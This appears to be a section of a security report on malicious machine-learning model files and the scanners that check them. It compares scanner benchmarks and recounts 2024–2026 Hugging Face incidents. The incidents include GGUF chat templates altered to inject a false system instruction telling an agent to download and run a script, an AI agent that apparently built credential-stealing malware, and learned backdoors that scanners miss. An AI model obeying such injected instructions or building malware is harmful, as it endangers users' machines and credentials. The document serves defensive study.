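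The same kind of error affects formats other than pickle. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) examines Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models. Skops asks users to approve any unfamiliar types in a file before loading it. The paper reports two flaws that could let the loader use a different function from the one the user had approved. The Skops developers fixed both in version 0.12.0.

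### Checks beyond pickle

Models made with Keras, another framework, need their own checks. A current Keras file is a ZIP archive that describes the model's layers in JSON, a data format, but a type of layer called Lambda can contain Python code. Keras's safe mode blocks this code by default, and a scanner can warn about such layers before anyone loads the file. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT KERAS 301* describes a stricter check by the commercial scanner Guardian, which compares every layer with Keras's standard layer names and reports any that do not match. This is an allowlist, so it also flags harmless custom layers.

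Keras files still need scanning when safe mode is on. Digregorio and colleagues found several ways for a file to run code despite it. Until version 3.11.3, Keras silently ignored the safe mode setting for one older file format. The researchers also showed that an attacker could distribute files exploiting these flaws without Hugging Face's scanners detecting them. Google's security team told them that it did not consider safe mode reliable enough to serve as a security boundary.

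A SavedModel file from the TensorFlow framework can be dangerous because of its operators, the individual steps of the model's calculation. Most do arithmetic, but ReadFile and WriteFile can access files on the computer. According to Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TF 301*, a malicious operator like these acts when someone uses the model to produce an answer, so a team could load the model without incident and wrongly conclude that it was safe. Scanners look for these operators by name. ONNX files are more restricted because they use a fixed set of operators, but developers can add others through external libraries, so ModelAudit flags custom ones.

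Some checks apply to many formats. For example, ModelAudit searches for embedded secrets, such as passwords and the keys that give programs access to online services. Secrets are usually left in a file by accident, but anyone who receives the file could use them. This check is especially useful before a company shares its own fine-tuned model.

ModelAudit also looks for ordinary programs hidden in model files. This is difficult because weights are long sequences of almost arbitrary bytes. Windows programs begin with the letters "MZ", which would occur by chance about 15,000 times in a gigabyte of random data. A useful check must therefore also test whether the bytes that follow have the structure of a program.

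A scanner can check that a GGUF file's declared sizes and positions match its contents, and report unexplained data or unfamiliar metadata entries. An unfamiliar entry only warrants a closer look, because communities may define their own. The chat template needs a separate check for text that appears only when the user's message contains a particular phrase. Promptfoo lists GGUF among ModelAudit's supported formats, but does not mention chat templates in its list of security checks.

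Python code that accompanies a model needs an ordinary code review, using tools designed for source code. For example, loading a model through PyTorch Hub downloads a repository and runs its loading code, and Digregorio and colleagues found that the service does no automatic security scanning. Model scanners may not check this code either, since Promptfoo's list of supported model formats does not include Python source files. A review covers only the version the reviewer read, so a company should keep using that version until someone has reviewed the next one.

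### Restricted loaders

A scanner reports on a file before anyone loads it, whereas a restricted loader blocks forbidden functions during loading. A scanner typically fails by missing a dangerous function, which may then run, while a restricted loader typically fails by blocking a harmless function it does not recognise, so the model does not load and work stops.

PyTorch's restricted loader, called weights-only mode, uses the same short allowlist for every model. PickleBall, developed by Kellas and colleagues, creates a separate list for each library. It analyses the library's source code, starting with the model class the user expects to load, and traces which other classes and functions are needed to rebuild the model. It then produces a list of what the file may import and a much shorter list of functions it may call. For the library that runs YOLO11, PickleBall allowed 1,816 imports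 but only 61 calls.

When a file imports anything else, PickleBall substitutes an empty placeholder and stops the program only if something tries to use it. This lets a model load even if it contains an unfamiliar training record that no one needs. The disadvantage is that PickleBall may stop the program later, when the model is already in use.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall and PyTorch's weights-only mode on 252 harmless models and 84 that they classed as malicious, one of which Qin and colleagues later found to be harmless. Both loaders blocked all 84. PickleBall also refused 51 of the harmless models and weights-only mode refused 95, but these refusals involved only a few libraries.

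| Library | Harmless models tested | Loaded by weights-only mode | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |

How practical a restricted loader is therefore depends on which libraries a company uses. For the eleven other libraries, the weights-only mode caused no loading failures in this test. It loaded none of the models from four libraries, so a company that uses one of them can expect problems from the start. Kellas and colleagues also examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and found that 15.4% had at least one file that the weights-only mode would not load.

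PickleBall helped most with flair and least with the YOLO models. Kellas and colleagues attribute the remaining YOLO failures to files that refer to the same part of the library by different names. Qin and colleagues instead emphasise that YOLO models use custom or potentially harmful functions such as `getattr`. Better name matching would be a simple repair for the first problem, but allowing `getattr` to solve the second would weaken the protection.

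Refusing to load a file can also lead developers to turn off the protection. The flair library turns off weights-only mode, even in recent versions of PyTorch, so that its own models will load.

Neither loader guarantees safety. An attacker might combine permitted functions in a harmful way, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack. Ohayon and colleagues object that PickleBall trusts the library's source code, so an attacker who tampered with the library could add dangerous functions to the list of permitted ones. This is a limitation, but such an attacker might not need a malicious model, because the altered library could run harmful code itself.

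PickleBall also takes some work to set up. It produced each list in less than 30 seconds, but Kellas and colleagues first had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand. Users need a new list when a library changes. A restricted loader is still valuable after a clean scan because it can block a function that the scanner missed.

### Backdoors in the weights

None of these methods can detect a backdoor that a model learned during training, because the backdoor changes only the numbers in the file. The file imports no extra function, so denylists and allowlists have nothing to flag, and DITTO would correctly find that the file only rebuilds a model.

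Kellas and colleagues say that PickleBall does not address backdoors in the weights, and recommend other layers of defence. Safetensors does not protect against these backdoors either, because it stores a model's weights unchanged.

Some scanners do examine a model's weights. ModelAudit uses statistics to look for unusual weights as signs of a possible backdoor. Unusual weights do not prove that a model is malicious, however, and a backdoor need not produce them. Promptfoo's description of the check gives no detection rate, so a company should treat an alert as a reason for further tests and not rely much on a clean result.

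A scanner can also run the model and search for inputs that sharply change its behaviour. This can reveal a trigger that nobody knew about, but there are too many possible phrases to try them all, so the search has to rely on clues about where a trigger might be. It can fail if the trigger is long or depends on several conditions.

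## Controlled tests of scanner accuracy

In a controlled test, researchers run scanners on files they have already labeled malicious or benign, then compare the verdicts with the labels. The AICM requires such tests but sets no passing score. Published results for the same scanner range from almost perfect to almost useless, and much of the difference comes from how researchers chose the files and counted the results.

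### Accuracy metrics

A true positive is a malicious file that the scanner flags, and a false negative is a malicious file that it passes. A true negative is a benign file that the scanner passes, and a false positive, or false alarm, is a benign file that it flags. Most studies combine these counts in four ways:

*precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)*

*recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)*

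*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

*false-alarm rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives)*

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of malicious files that the scanner detects. F1 is high only when both are high. A scanner that flags everything has perfect recall, but its precision is poor unless most of the files are malicious.

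These formulas leave out any file on which the scanner reached no verdict. The decision rate fills that gap:

*decision rate = files with a definite verdict ÷ all labelled files*

Precision also depends on how common malicious files are. Suppose a scanner detects every malicious file and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. In a test with 100 files of each kind, it raises 101 alerts, and 99% of them are correct. Among 10,000 files of which 10 are malicious, it raises about 110 alerts, and 9% are correct.

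In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran several static scanners on 10,000 models from public hubs. Between them, the scanners flagged 565 models, but a manual check confirmed only eight as malicious, a precision of 1.4%.

### The eBay benchmark

In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three free scanners: ModelScan 0.8.6, ModelAudit 0.2.52 and Fickling 0.1.12. The researchers work at eBay, which makes none of these tools.

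The researchers built 170 pickle and PyTorch files and grouped them into 145 families. Some files were renamed copies of others, and counting each family once stops the copies from inflating the results. Seventy families were malicious and 65 were benign. The other ten were deliberately damaged pickles that the researchers left unlabelled, so the accuracy figures cover 135 families.

Each scan could end in one of six ways:

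| Outcome | Meaning | Definite verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | The scan finished and reported the danger under test | Yes |
| Clean | The scan finished and did not report that danger | Yes |
| Not applicable | The scanner does not claim to cover the format | No |
| Scan incomplete | The scan did not establish a verdict | No |
| Scanner error | The scanner failed, or its output was unreadable | No |
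| Non-security finding | The scanner reported something else, such as a licensing problem | No |

The results for the labelled families were:

| | ModelScan | ModelAudit | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious families detected | 22 | 70 | 60 |
| Malicious families passed as clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious families without a verdict | 48 | 0 | 10 |
| Benign families passed as clean | 45 | 5 | 0 |
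| Benign families flagged | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| Benign families without a verdict | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Decision rate | 49.6% | 100% | 81.5% |
| F1, counting only verdicts | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| F1, counting undecided malicious families as missed | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

ModelScan made no mistakes in the 67 verdicts it reached, so its precision and recall were both 100% (22 of 22) and its F1 was 1.00. But it reached verdicts on only 49.6% of the 135 families. It detected 22 of the 70 malicious families, so counting the undecided ones as missed lowers its recall to 31% and moves it from first place to last.

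The harm this does depends on how a company handles undecided files. If its software treats them as clean, 48 malicious families get through. If it blocks them, it stops all 70 malicious families but also 20 of the 65 benign ones. That would be a better result than ModelAudit's, which flagged 60 benign families, but someone would still have to judge the blocked files without any finding from the scanner.

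Lan and colleagues do not explain why so many ModelScan scans were incomplete. The 60-second time limit cannot account for most of them, because 95% of ModelScan's runs ended within about 16 seconds. It is therefore unclear whether a different version or setting would solve the problem.

ModelAudit and Fickling each detected all 48 malicious families that ModelScan left undecided. ModelAudit also flagged all 20 benign families that ModelScan left undecided, so its alerts did not distinguish malicious families from benign ones in this group. Fickling detected no malicious family that ModelAudit had missed.

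The researchers also checked whether a misleading file name would change a scanner's verdict. It did not in any of 15 comparisons, which covered five malicious families and all three scanners.

### Warnings about risky but harmless files

Custom serialization in benign files caused all the false alarms in the eBay benchmark. These files contained harmless instructions for rebuilding unusual objects. Lan and colleagues scored each scanner on whether it correctly classified files as malicious or benign, but they acknowledge that ModelAudit and Fickling may instead be designed to detect anything in a file that can run code.

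Counting these warnings as errors is reasonable. A company needs to know whether the particular model it wants to use is dangerous, and it cannot learn this from a warning that appears for both harmful and harmless files.

On the other hand, a company may reasonably refuse any file that can run code, whatever the code does today. Under that policy, ModelAudit's 60 warnings would be correct, and ModelScan would look much worse because the 40 of those 60 families it passed as clean would count as misses. A company should therefore decide what it wants a scanner to find before it compares false-alarm rates.

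Some warnings are wrong under either policy. When Ali and Case ran ModelAudit on 252 benign models, it flagged 91. It misidentified parameter names as dangerous functions in some cases and matched ordinary tables of weights to the pattern of a known vulnerability in others. It also reported vulnerabilities tied to particular software versions. Ali and Case count these as false alarms too, but a company following MDS-02 might want these warnings because the control covers vulnerabilities as well as attacks.

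The eBay benchmark has other limits, most of which Lan and colleagues state. A program generated all the files, so they cannot represent real malware or an attacker who adapts to the scanner. The benchmark did not include Safetensors, ONNX or GGUF files. More than half of the labelled families were malicious, which makes precision far higher than it would be in normal use. The benign files were also unusually hard to classify, because at least 50 of the 65 families used custom serialization. This probably helps explain why ModelAudit's false-alarm rate was 92% on this benchmark and 36% on the popular models that Ali and Case used.

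### PickleBench

Qin and colleagues built PickleBench, a set of 959 benign and 92 malicious files, to compare their own scanner, DITTO, with three existing ones. The error rates below cover only the files that each tool scanned successfully.

| Scanner | Decision rate | Malicious files missed | Benign files flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.966 |
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.776 |
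| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% | 0.382 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.147 |

ModelScan's miss rate again understates the problem. The percentages imply that ModelScan reached a verdict on 83 of the 92 malicious files and missed seven of those, so it detected 76, or 83% of the total.

DITTO's lead is large, but the choice of files favoured it. The benign files include 21 that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled unsafe, and Qin and colleagues had already found that all three existing scanners flagged every one. These 21 files account for more than half of ModelScan's roughly 37 false alarms, and without them ModelScan's F1 would rise from 0.776 to about 0.87. Nine of the malicious files were attacks chosen or built to expose weaknesses in existing scanners. The other 83 came from the collection that Kellas and colleagues assembled to test PickleBall, so most of the malicious files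 were not selected with DITTO in mind.

The F1 of 0.966 is an average over three runs with DITTO's default language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DITTO made no errors with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed some files, which lowered its F1 to 0.830. A company that uses DITTO with another language model cannot assume that the published accuracy applies.

When the researchers gave the default language model the full record of each file instead of the shortened one, false alarms rose from 7 to 50 and 8 files received no verdict.

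### SafePickle

Ohayon and colleagues tested SafePickle, their set of classifiers, on 727 files from Hugging Face. They labelled the files by converting each pickle into ordinary Python code and reading it. Their best classifier detected 87.5% of the malicious files and passed 96.9% of the benign ones. They report an F1 of 90%, compared with 63% for Fickling, the best existing tool.

These two scores are not directly comparable because SafePickle, as a classifier, had to learn from some of the files and could be tested only on the rest. Its reported percentages are consistent with detecting 14 of 16 malicious files and passing 126 of 130 benign ones. With so few malicious files, one more miss would have lowered the detection rate by about six percentage points.

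The same counts give an F1 of 82% under the usual formula. The reported 90% matches the average of the F1 scores for malicious and benign files, whereas PickleScan's score in the same comparison follows the usual formula. Fickling's percentages are consistent only with a total of 77 or 154 files, so it was probably scored on a small part of the collection.

The comparison also includes VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs. It detected about 8% of the malicious files. However, the researchers sent it only each file's hash, so it could recognise a file only if someone had already submitted an identical one. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well those antivirus programs would have done if they had scanned the files.

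Ohayon and colleagues also tested SafePickle, the classifier they had trained on their own files, on the collection from Kellas and colleagues. It detected 93% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the benign ones. PickleScan did better on both measures, at 97.2% and 92.6%. The researchers report F1 scores of 81% for SafePickle and 87% for PickleScan. SafePickle's true score may be lower, because the usual formula gives at most about 60% for those detection and false-alarm rates in a collection of this size.

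The drop seems to come from the unfamiliar files. When the researchers trained a classifier on part of the second collection and tested it on another part, it detected 92.9% of malicious files and passed 94.2% of benign ones.

SafePickle detected every file in two small sets of difficult files. One set had nine files that the researchers recreated from a study of scanner evasion, and the other had five working malware files. PickleScan and ModelScan each detected four of the five malware files, and Fickling detected one.

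### Running the model to judge it

Ali and Case's own tool, ModelShield, instead loads and runs each model in isolation and monitors the resulting system calls, such as those to open a file or connect to another computer. It reports a model only if these calls match a known attack pattern.

They tested it on the 252 benign and 84 malicious models from Kellas and colleagues. ModelShield raised no false alarms but detected only 47 of the malicious models. It missed the other 37 for several reasons:

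- 23 ran but did nothing harmful, and 16 of these only printed a message.
- Five needed software that was missing from the test computer. ModelShield detected them once the researchers had installed it.
- Four were designed for Windows, while the test computer ran Linux.
- Four were faulty or referred to missing files.
- One was benign and had the wrong label.

Ali and Case argue that none of these was an error of judgement, because ModelShield reported any harmful behaviour it observed. This describes the tool fairly, but a company that relied on ModelShield alone would still have opened files containing planted commands. Even a command that only prints a message shows that someone has tampered with the model, and the next version of the file could contain a damaging one.

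ModelTracer, an earlier tool that also monitors a model as it loads, performed similarly on the same files. Kellas and colleagues found that it detected 44 of the 84 malicious models and raised no false alarms.

Ali and Case also tested scanners on 25 pickle-based attacks from earlier research on evasion. They fall into two classes.

| Class of attack | ModelScan | PickleScan | Fickling | ModelAudit | ModelShield |
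|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different function with a harmful effect (15 files) | 7 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| A different way of packaging or encoding the pickle (10 files) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

The static scanners did worst on files with unusual packaging, a weakness that a longer list of dangerous functions would not fix. ModelShield may be less accurate in practice than its perfect score suggests, because the researchers made each file attempt something that ModelShield can observe. It could miss an attack that waited for a particular date or input.

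### Formats other than pickle

The accuracy tests described so far used pickle-based files. Digregorio and colleagues tested Hugging Face's scanners on other model formats. With the hub's permission, they uploaded seven malicious and four benign files, including files that exploited the Keras and Skops flaws they had discovered. They did this several weeks after the flaws became public, so the scanners' developers had some time to respond.

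Hugging Face ran four scanners on each of the eleven files. ClamAV, a general antivirus program, found no issue in any file, and PickleScan classed every file as "not a pickle". Any detections therefore came from the other two, the commercial scanners made by Protect AI and JFrog.

| Format and content | Files | Protect AI | JFrog | Hub's final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras (.keras), malicious | 3 | Flagged 2 | Flagged 1, no result for 1 | Unsafe for 2, no label for 1 |
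| Keras (.keras), harmless Lambda layer | 1 | Flagged | Flagged | Unsafe |
| Keras (.keras), no Lambda layer | 1 | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| Older Keras format (HDF5), malicious | 1 | No result | Flagged | Unsafe |
| Older Keras format (HDF5), harmless Lambda layer | 1 | Flagged | Flagged | Unsafe |
| Older Keras format (HDF5), no Lambda layer | 1 | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| Skops, malicious | 2 | No issue | "Not a model" | Safe |
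| Pickle, malicious | 1 | Flagged | Flagged | Unsafe |

The two Skops results are the most worrying because the hub labelled both malicious files "Safe" even though none of the scanners supported the format. In the eBay benchmark's terms, the correct outcome was "not applicable". People may well rely on such a label. In a survey by the same researchers, 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models said they would feel more comfortable loading one from a hub with built-in scanners.

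The scanners did not reliably distinguish harmful from harmless code in the Lambda layers of Keras files. JFrog reported malicious code in both files with harmless Lambda layers. Protect AI labeled the same two files suspicious but found no issue in a .keras file with a malicious Lambda layer.

Using several scanners helped because the hub adopts the most severe verdict. JFrog detected one malicious file that Protect AI missed, and Protect AI caught another malicious Keras file that JFrog had passed. Under the same rule, every false alarm also produced an "Unsafe" label.

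PickleScan did not recognise the malicious pickle under its original name but flagged the same file when the researchers uploaded it with certain other extensions. The three scanners in the eBay benchmark did not have this problem in the renaming test, but that benchmark did not include PickleScan.

Eleven files are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the scanners may have improved since 2025. Ali and Case tested four attacks that use TensorFlow's SavedModel format, which PickleScan and Fickling do not support. ModelScan flagged two of the attacks and ModelAudit flagged all four, but both tools gave the same warnings for benign models that used the same operations. The researchers therefore did not count these warnings as detections, although a more lenient study might have reported that ModelAudit detected every attack.

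None of these studies measured scanner accuracy on GGUF files or chat templates, so a company that mainly uses GGUF models cannot assume that a scanner with a good score on pickle files will protect it.

### Why results for the same scanner differ

The table below compares four scanners. The first figure in each cell is the share of malicious files detected, and the second is the share of benign files flagged. The rows for the eBay benchmark and PickleBench include only files that received a verdict.

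| Study and files | ModelScan | PickleScan | Fickling | ModelAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues, eBay benchmark | 100% / 0% | – | 100% / 100% | 100% / 92% |
| Qin and colleagues, PickleBench | 92% / 5% | 100% / 29% | 99% / 99.5% | – |
| Ohayon and colleagues, own collection | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% | 57% / 14% | – |
| Ohayon and colleagues, PickleBall collection | 100% / 100% | 97% / 7% | 88% / 43% | – |
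| Ali and Case, PickleBall collection | 89% / 6% | 94% / 6% | 2% / 100% | 98% / 36% |

A scanner's test results can depend heavily on the choice of files. Ohayon and colleagues ran one version of PickleScan on two collections, and it flagged every benign file in the first but only 7% of those in the second.

Collections also leave out attacks that the people who assembled them could not detect. Existing scanners had found 82 of the 84 malicious models in the PickleBall collection, so the collection contains few attacks that those scanners miss. A high detection rate on it is therefore weaker evidence of a scanner's accuracy than it appears.

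Studies still report different results when they test nearly the same files. On the PickleBall collection, Ohayon and colleagues report that ModelScan flagged every benign file, while Ali and Case report that it flagged 16 of 252. Kellas and colleagues also found 16, so that figure is more credible. Ohayon and colleagues counted any issue in ModelScan's output as a detection, but this does not obviously explain such a large gap.

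Fickling's 2% detection rate counts failed scans as missed detections. Ali and Case explain that Fickling could not read PyTorch archives and crashed on some instructions, but their table has no category for a scan without a verdict. Lan and colleagues would have recorded such failures separately.

F1 depends strongly on the proportion of malicious files in the test collection. In both the eBay benchmark and PickleBench, Fickling flagged almost every file it could judge, whether malicious or benign. Its F1 was 0.71 on the eBay benchmark and 0.147 on PickleBench, mainly because more than half of the files it judged in the eBay benchmark were malicious, compared with about 9% in PickleBench. F1 scores from different collections are therefore not directly comparable.

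Researchers also disagree about what counts as malicious. PickleBench classes the models that only print a message as malicious and credits DITTO for detecting them, but a tool that looks for harmful behaviour will not flag them. Settings can matter just as much. Fickling produced very different results with its two allowlists.

Software versions seem to explain less of the variation. Kellas and colleagues (2025) and Ali and Case (2026) report identical counts for ModelScan on the same files. PickleScan versions 0.0.30 and 1.0.4 also produced similar results on those files. A new version can still introduce or fix a fault, so testers should always report the version they used.

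### Researchers who test their own tools

PickleBall, DITTO, SafePickle and ModelShield were each tested by the people who built them. This gives the researchers a reason to emphasise the measures and comparisons that suit their tool, though it does not make the results false. Ali and Case stress that ModelShield was the only tool in their comparison without false alarms, but its F1 on the same files was 0.72, below ModelScan's 0.86 and PickleScan's 0.88. Ohayon and colleagues highlight that SafePickle's F1 beat PickleBall's on the PickleBall collection, but they leave PickleScan's higher score out of their summary.

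Companies that sell scanners publish comparisons too. In *ModelAudit vs ModelScan*, Webster compared the two tools on 11 test files, five of them pickles. Webster is chief executive of Promptfoo, which makes ModelAudit. A test this small, with files chosen by one competitor, can show that a scanner recognises particular attacks but not how often it is right.

Public test materials make these conflicts of interest easier to manage. Promptfoo published its test set-up, and Ali and Case released ModelShield's code and test files. Ohayon and colleagues released their labelled files but kept their code private. Lan and colleagues published the most complete record, including the raw output of all 510 scans, so a company can check how they classified each result or rerun the test with a newer version of a scanner.

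## What scans of public model hubs and real attacks show

Scans of public hubs cover the files people publish, so they can indicate how common risky formats are and which kinds of attack are in circulation. They cannot measure how many attacks a scanner misses because, unlike in a controlled test, nobody knows beforehand which files are malicious. The best-documented attacks of 2026 relied mainly on chat templates and bundled code, which a scanner built for pickles may not read.

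### Pickle files and the hub's labels

Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle-based files in 9.3% of the popular Hugging Face repositories they surveyed. If a company picked twelve of those surveyed repositories at random, the chance that at least one contained a pickle would be 1 − 0.907¹², or about 69%. Real choices aren't random, but a company that tries out several models should expect to encounter pickle files.

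Hugging Face labels the pickles it scans. The survey's results were:

| Hugging Face's label | Pickle-based files | Share | Publisher and monthly downloads of the most popular file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 61% | OpenAI, 7.2 million |
| Caution | 2,998 | 31% | NVIDIA, 1.5 million |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% | BoltzGen, 0.6 million |
| No valid result | 685 | 7% | IBM Granite, 2.6 million |

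The "caution" label causes the most work. A company that blocked every file with this label would lose almost a third of the pickles in the sample, including popular ones from NVIDIA. If it reviewed them by hand instead, it would have to examine about 31 of every hundred pickles it downloaded.

All 21 "unsafe" labels in the survey were false alarms, but this doesn't make the label worthless, because the sample probably contained few attacks. The survey covered only popular repositories, and Hugging Face disables malicious ones it learns about.

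To find out whether the 685 files without a valid result used pickle, the researchers loaded the PyTorch files in an isolated container, opened the NumPy files with pickle loading disabled, and looked inside the NeMo archives. They then ran scanners on the files, and PickleScan could read 98.4% of them. A company can therefore get most of the missing results by running PickleScan itself, although the tool wrongly flagged about 23% of the files it read. Qin and colleagues classed all 685 files as benign, so the missing results did not conceal an attack in this sample.

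### Pickle attacks in 2024 and 2025

Earlier scans of model hubs found real attacks, mostly in pickle files. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes MalHug, a detection system that ran for about three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug monitored more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets, and the researchers identified 91 malicious models and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. Some of the code stole passwords from browsers or collected information about the computer. Because dataset-loading scripts can be malicious, data preparation can expose a company to hostile code even if it downloads no models.

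In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that the hub's scanner had not marked as unsafe. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, these models opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can send commands to the infected computer. Both files had unusual packaging and contained damaged pickles, which the scanner failed to handle properly. The harmful instructions in such a file can run before the loader reaches the damaged part and stops with an error.

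ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the method than an attack on specific victims. Hugging Face removed them within a day of ReversingLabs' report, and PickleScan's developers changed the tool to handle damaged files. The case still shows why a company should block files its scanner cannot finish reading. At about the same time, PyTorch made its restricted loader the default, which has since made ordinary malicious pickles less useful to attackers.

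### A trojan and altered templates in GGUF files

The largest hub scan of 2026 found that attackers had begun to use GGUF files, which many users regard as the safe alternative to pickle. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes the scan, which was done for a security project called Malspark. It covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November and found five malicious models from two accounts.

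Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, with 2.56 million gigabytes of weights between them. Downloading all of this would have been impractical, so Düzgün fetched only the header and the end of each file, and analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. Finally, Düzgün manually excluded repositories that other people had made for security testing or research, which left the five models.

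An account called Mir2k published two of them, both "uncensored" models (modified to refuse fewer requests). Each file had a Windows program attached after the end of the model data, in a part of the file that the usual software for running GGUF models doesn't read. The program did nothing by itself, but the chat template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. If a user copied that command into Windows' command line, it would extract the hidden program and start it. The program was a remote access trojan, which gives an attacker control of the computer. It could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency.

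The other account, timdedid, published three copies of one small model, aimed at people who connect a model to an AI agent that can run commands. When the user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a false system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

As in the experiments by Fogel and colleagues, the altered templates only added text to the conversation, so a sandbox would not have stopped them. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attack that combined this method with a hidden program and activated the template days after the upload.

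The dates below come from *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Düzgün, Faisal, 2026) and *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026).

| Date in November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 and 22 | timdedid uploads three identical models |
| 22 and 24 | Mir2k uploads two models that contain the trojan but have normal templates |
| 26 | Mir2k replaces both templates twice, about nine hours apart; Düzgün scans the hub |
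| 27 | Düzgün publishes the findings; all five models are still online, with 2,428 downloads |
| 28 | Faisal reports that Hugging Face has disabled all five for breaching its content policy |
| 29 | Cornelißen finds a copy of the timdedid model still available from Ollama, another source of models |

A check of only the templates of the Mir2k models on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. A check for unexplained data at the end of the file would have exposed both models from the day they were uploaded. The timdedid models had no hidden program, so only a template check could have caught them. A GGUF scan therefore needs both checks, and the change on 26 November is a reason to scan every new version of a file.

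People who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November have the trojan but not the command that starts it. They might never notice, because the model works normally.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. One reason is that Mir2k had compressed the trojan in one of the two files, removing the patterns that antivirus programs look for. Cornelißen adds that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 GB. One of the Mir2k models has nine billion parameters, so its weights would take up 4.5 GB even at half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression.

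Safetensors would have blocked half of the Mir2k attack. Düzgün notes that the safetensors loader rejects a file if the declared tensors do not fill it exactly, so nobody can attach a program to the end. The half that used the chat template would still work, because models in safetensors format have chat templates too, usually in a separate file.

Pillar Security, which described poisoned GGUF templates in July 2025, warned that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template online while the download contains a different one. A company should therefore inspect the template inside the downloaded file rather than rely on the hub page.

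### What the Malspark scan could not find

Only about 7% of the 3.27 million repositories held GGUF files, and the checks that Düzgün describes examine the structure of these files and their templates. The five malicious models therefore give a more meaningful rate when divided by the 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, or about one in 45,000. This rate includes only attacks that the method could detect.

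The scan read only the two ends of each file, which left out the weights that make up nearly all of it. It could not have found a backdoor that a model had learned in training, or a program hidden among the weights. Researchers demonstrated hiding a program this way as early as 2021, and Düzgün reproduced it for GGUF in the laboratory. A template that altered answers subtly, such as by favouring one company's products, would be harder to recognise than one that inserts a command. The scan covered a single day, so it missed anything that Hugging Face had already removed or that an attacker uploaded later.

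File scans also cannot flag empty repositories. Mir2k had created twelve of them, named after models that developers were expected to release, such as Qwen4-27B. The attacker may have planned to fill them when people began searching for those names. The account's age and history might have made a careful user suspicious.

Local Model Watch labelled the findings unconfirmed because they came from one blog post and Hugging Face had not commented. Some later evidence supports them. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, and Cornelißen established that the file on Ollama had the same hash as one Düzgün had identified as malicious, which confirms that the file existed and had spread to a second platform. The description of what the trojan does still rests mainly on Düzgün's analysis.

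### Attacks in the code around a model

Two days before the Malspark scan, JFrog reported an attack that relied mainly on bundled Python code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. On 24 November a new account published what it presented as a fine-tuned version of a Llama 3.2 model. The repository contained a program for stealing credentials and no genuine weights. The attacker had given the program three chances to run:

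| Location of the code | When it runs | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Python files named in the model's configuration | The user lets the loading library run custom code | Refusing custom code |
| Two pickle files | The user loads them without restrictions | PyTorch's default setting since version 2.6 |
| The chat template | The software processes templates without a sandbox | The sandbox in the Transformers library |

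A user with current software and default settings would therefore have had some protection against the pickles and the template. The Python files were more dangerous because some legitimate models also need custom code to run, so users get used to allowing it.

The program collected passwords and access keys from the computer that loaded the model and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. This traffic could look like ordinary use of the hub to a company's network monitoring. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models download from the hub but not upload to it, which blocks this kind of theft even if every scanner has missed the attack.

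JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built and tested the repository. The evidence was unusually good because the program first ran on the agent's own machine, 14 seconds after the upload, and published the agent's credentials. JFrog did not identify the person directing the agent.

About five hours later, the same account published a second repository under a new name. It contained no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning for it. A pickle scanner has nothing to examine in such a repository, so it should report "not applicable", but users who see no warning may assume that someone has checked the model. Simply checking for weights would have exposed the repository, because it was presented as a language model and could not be one without them. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

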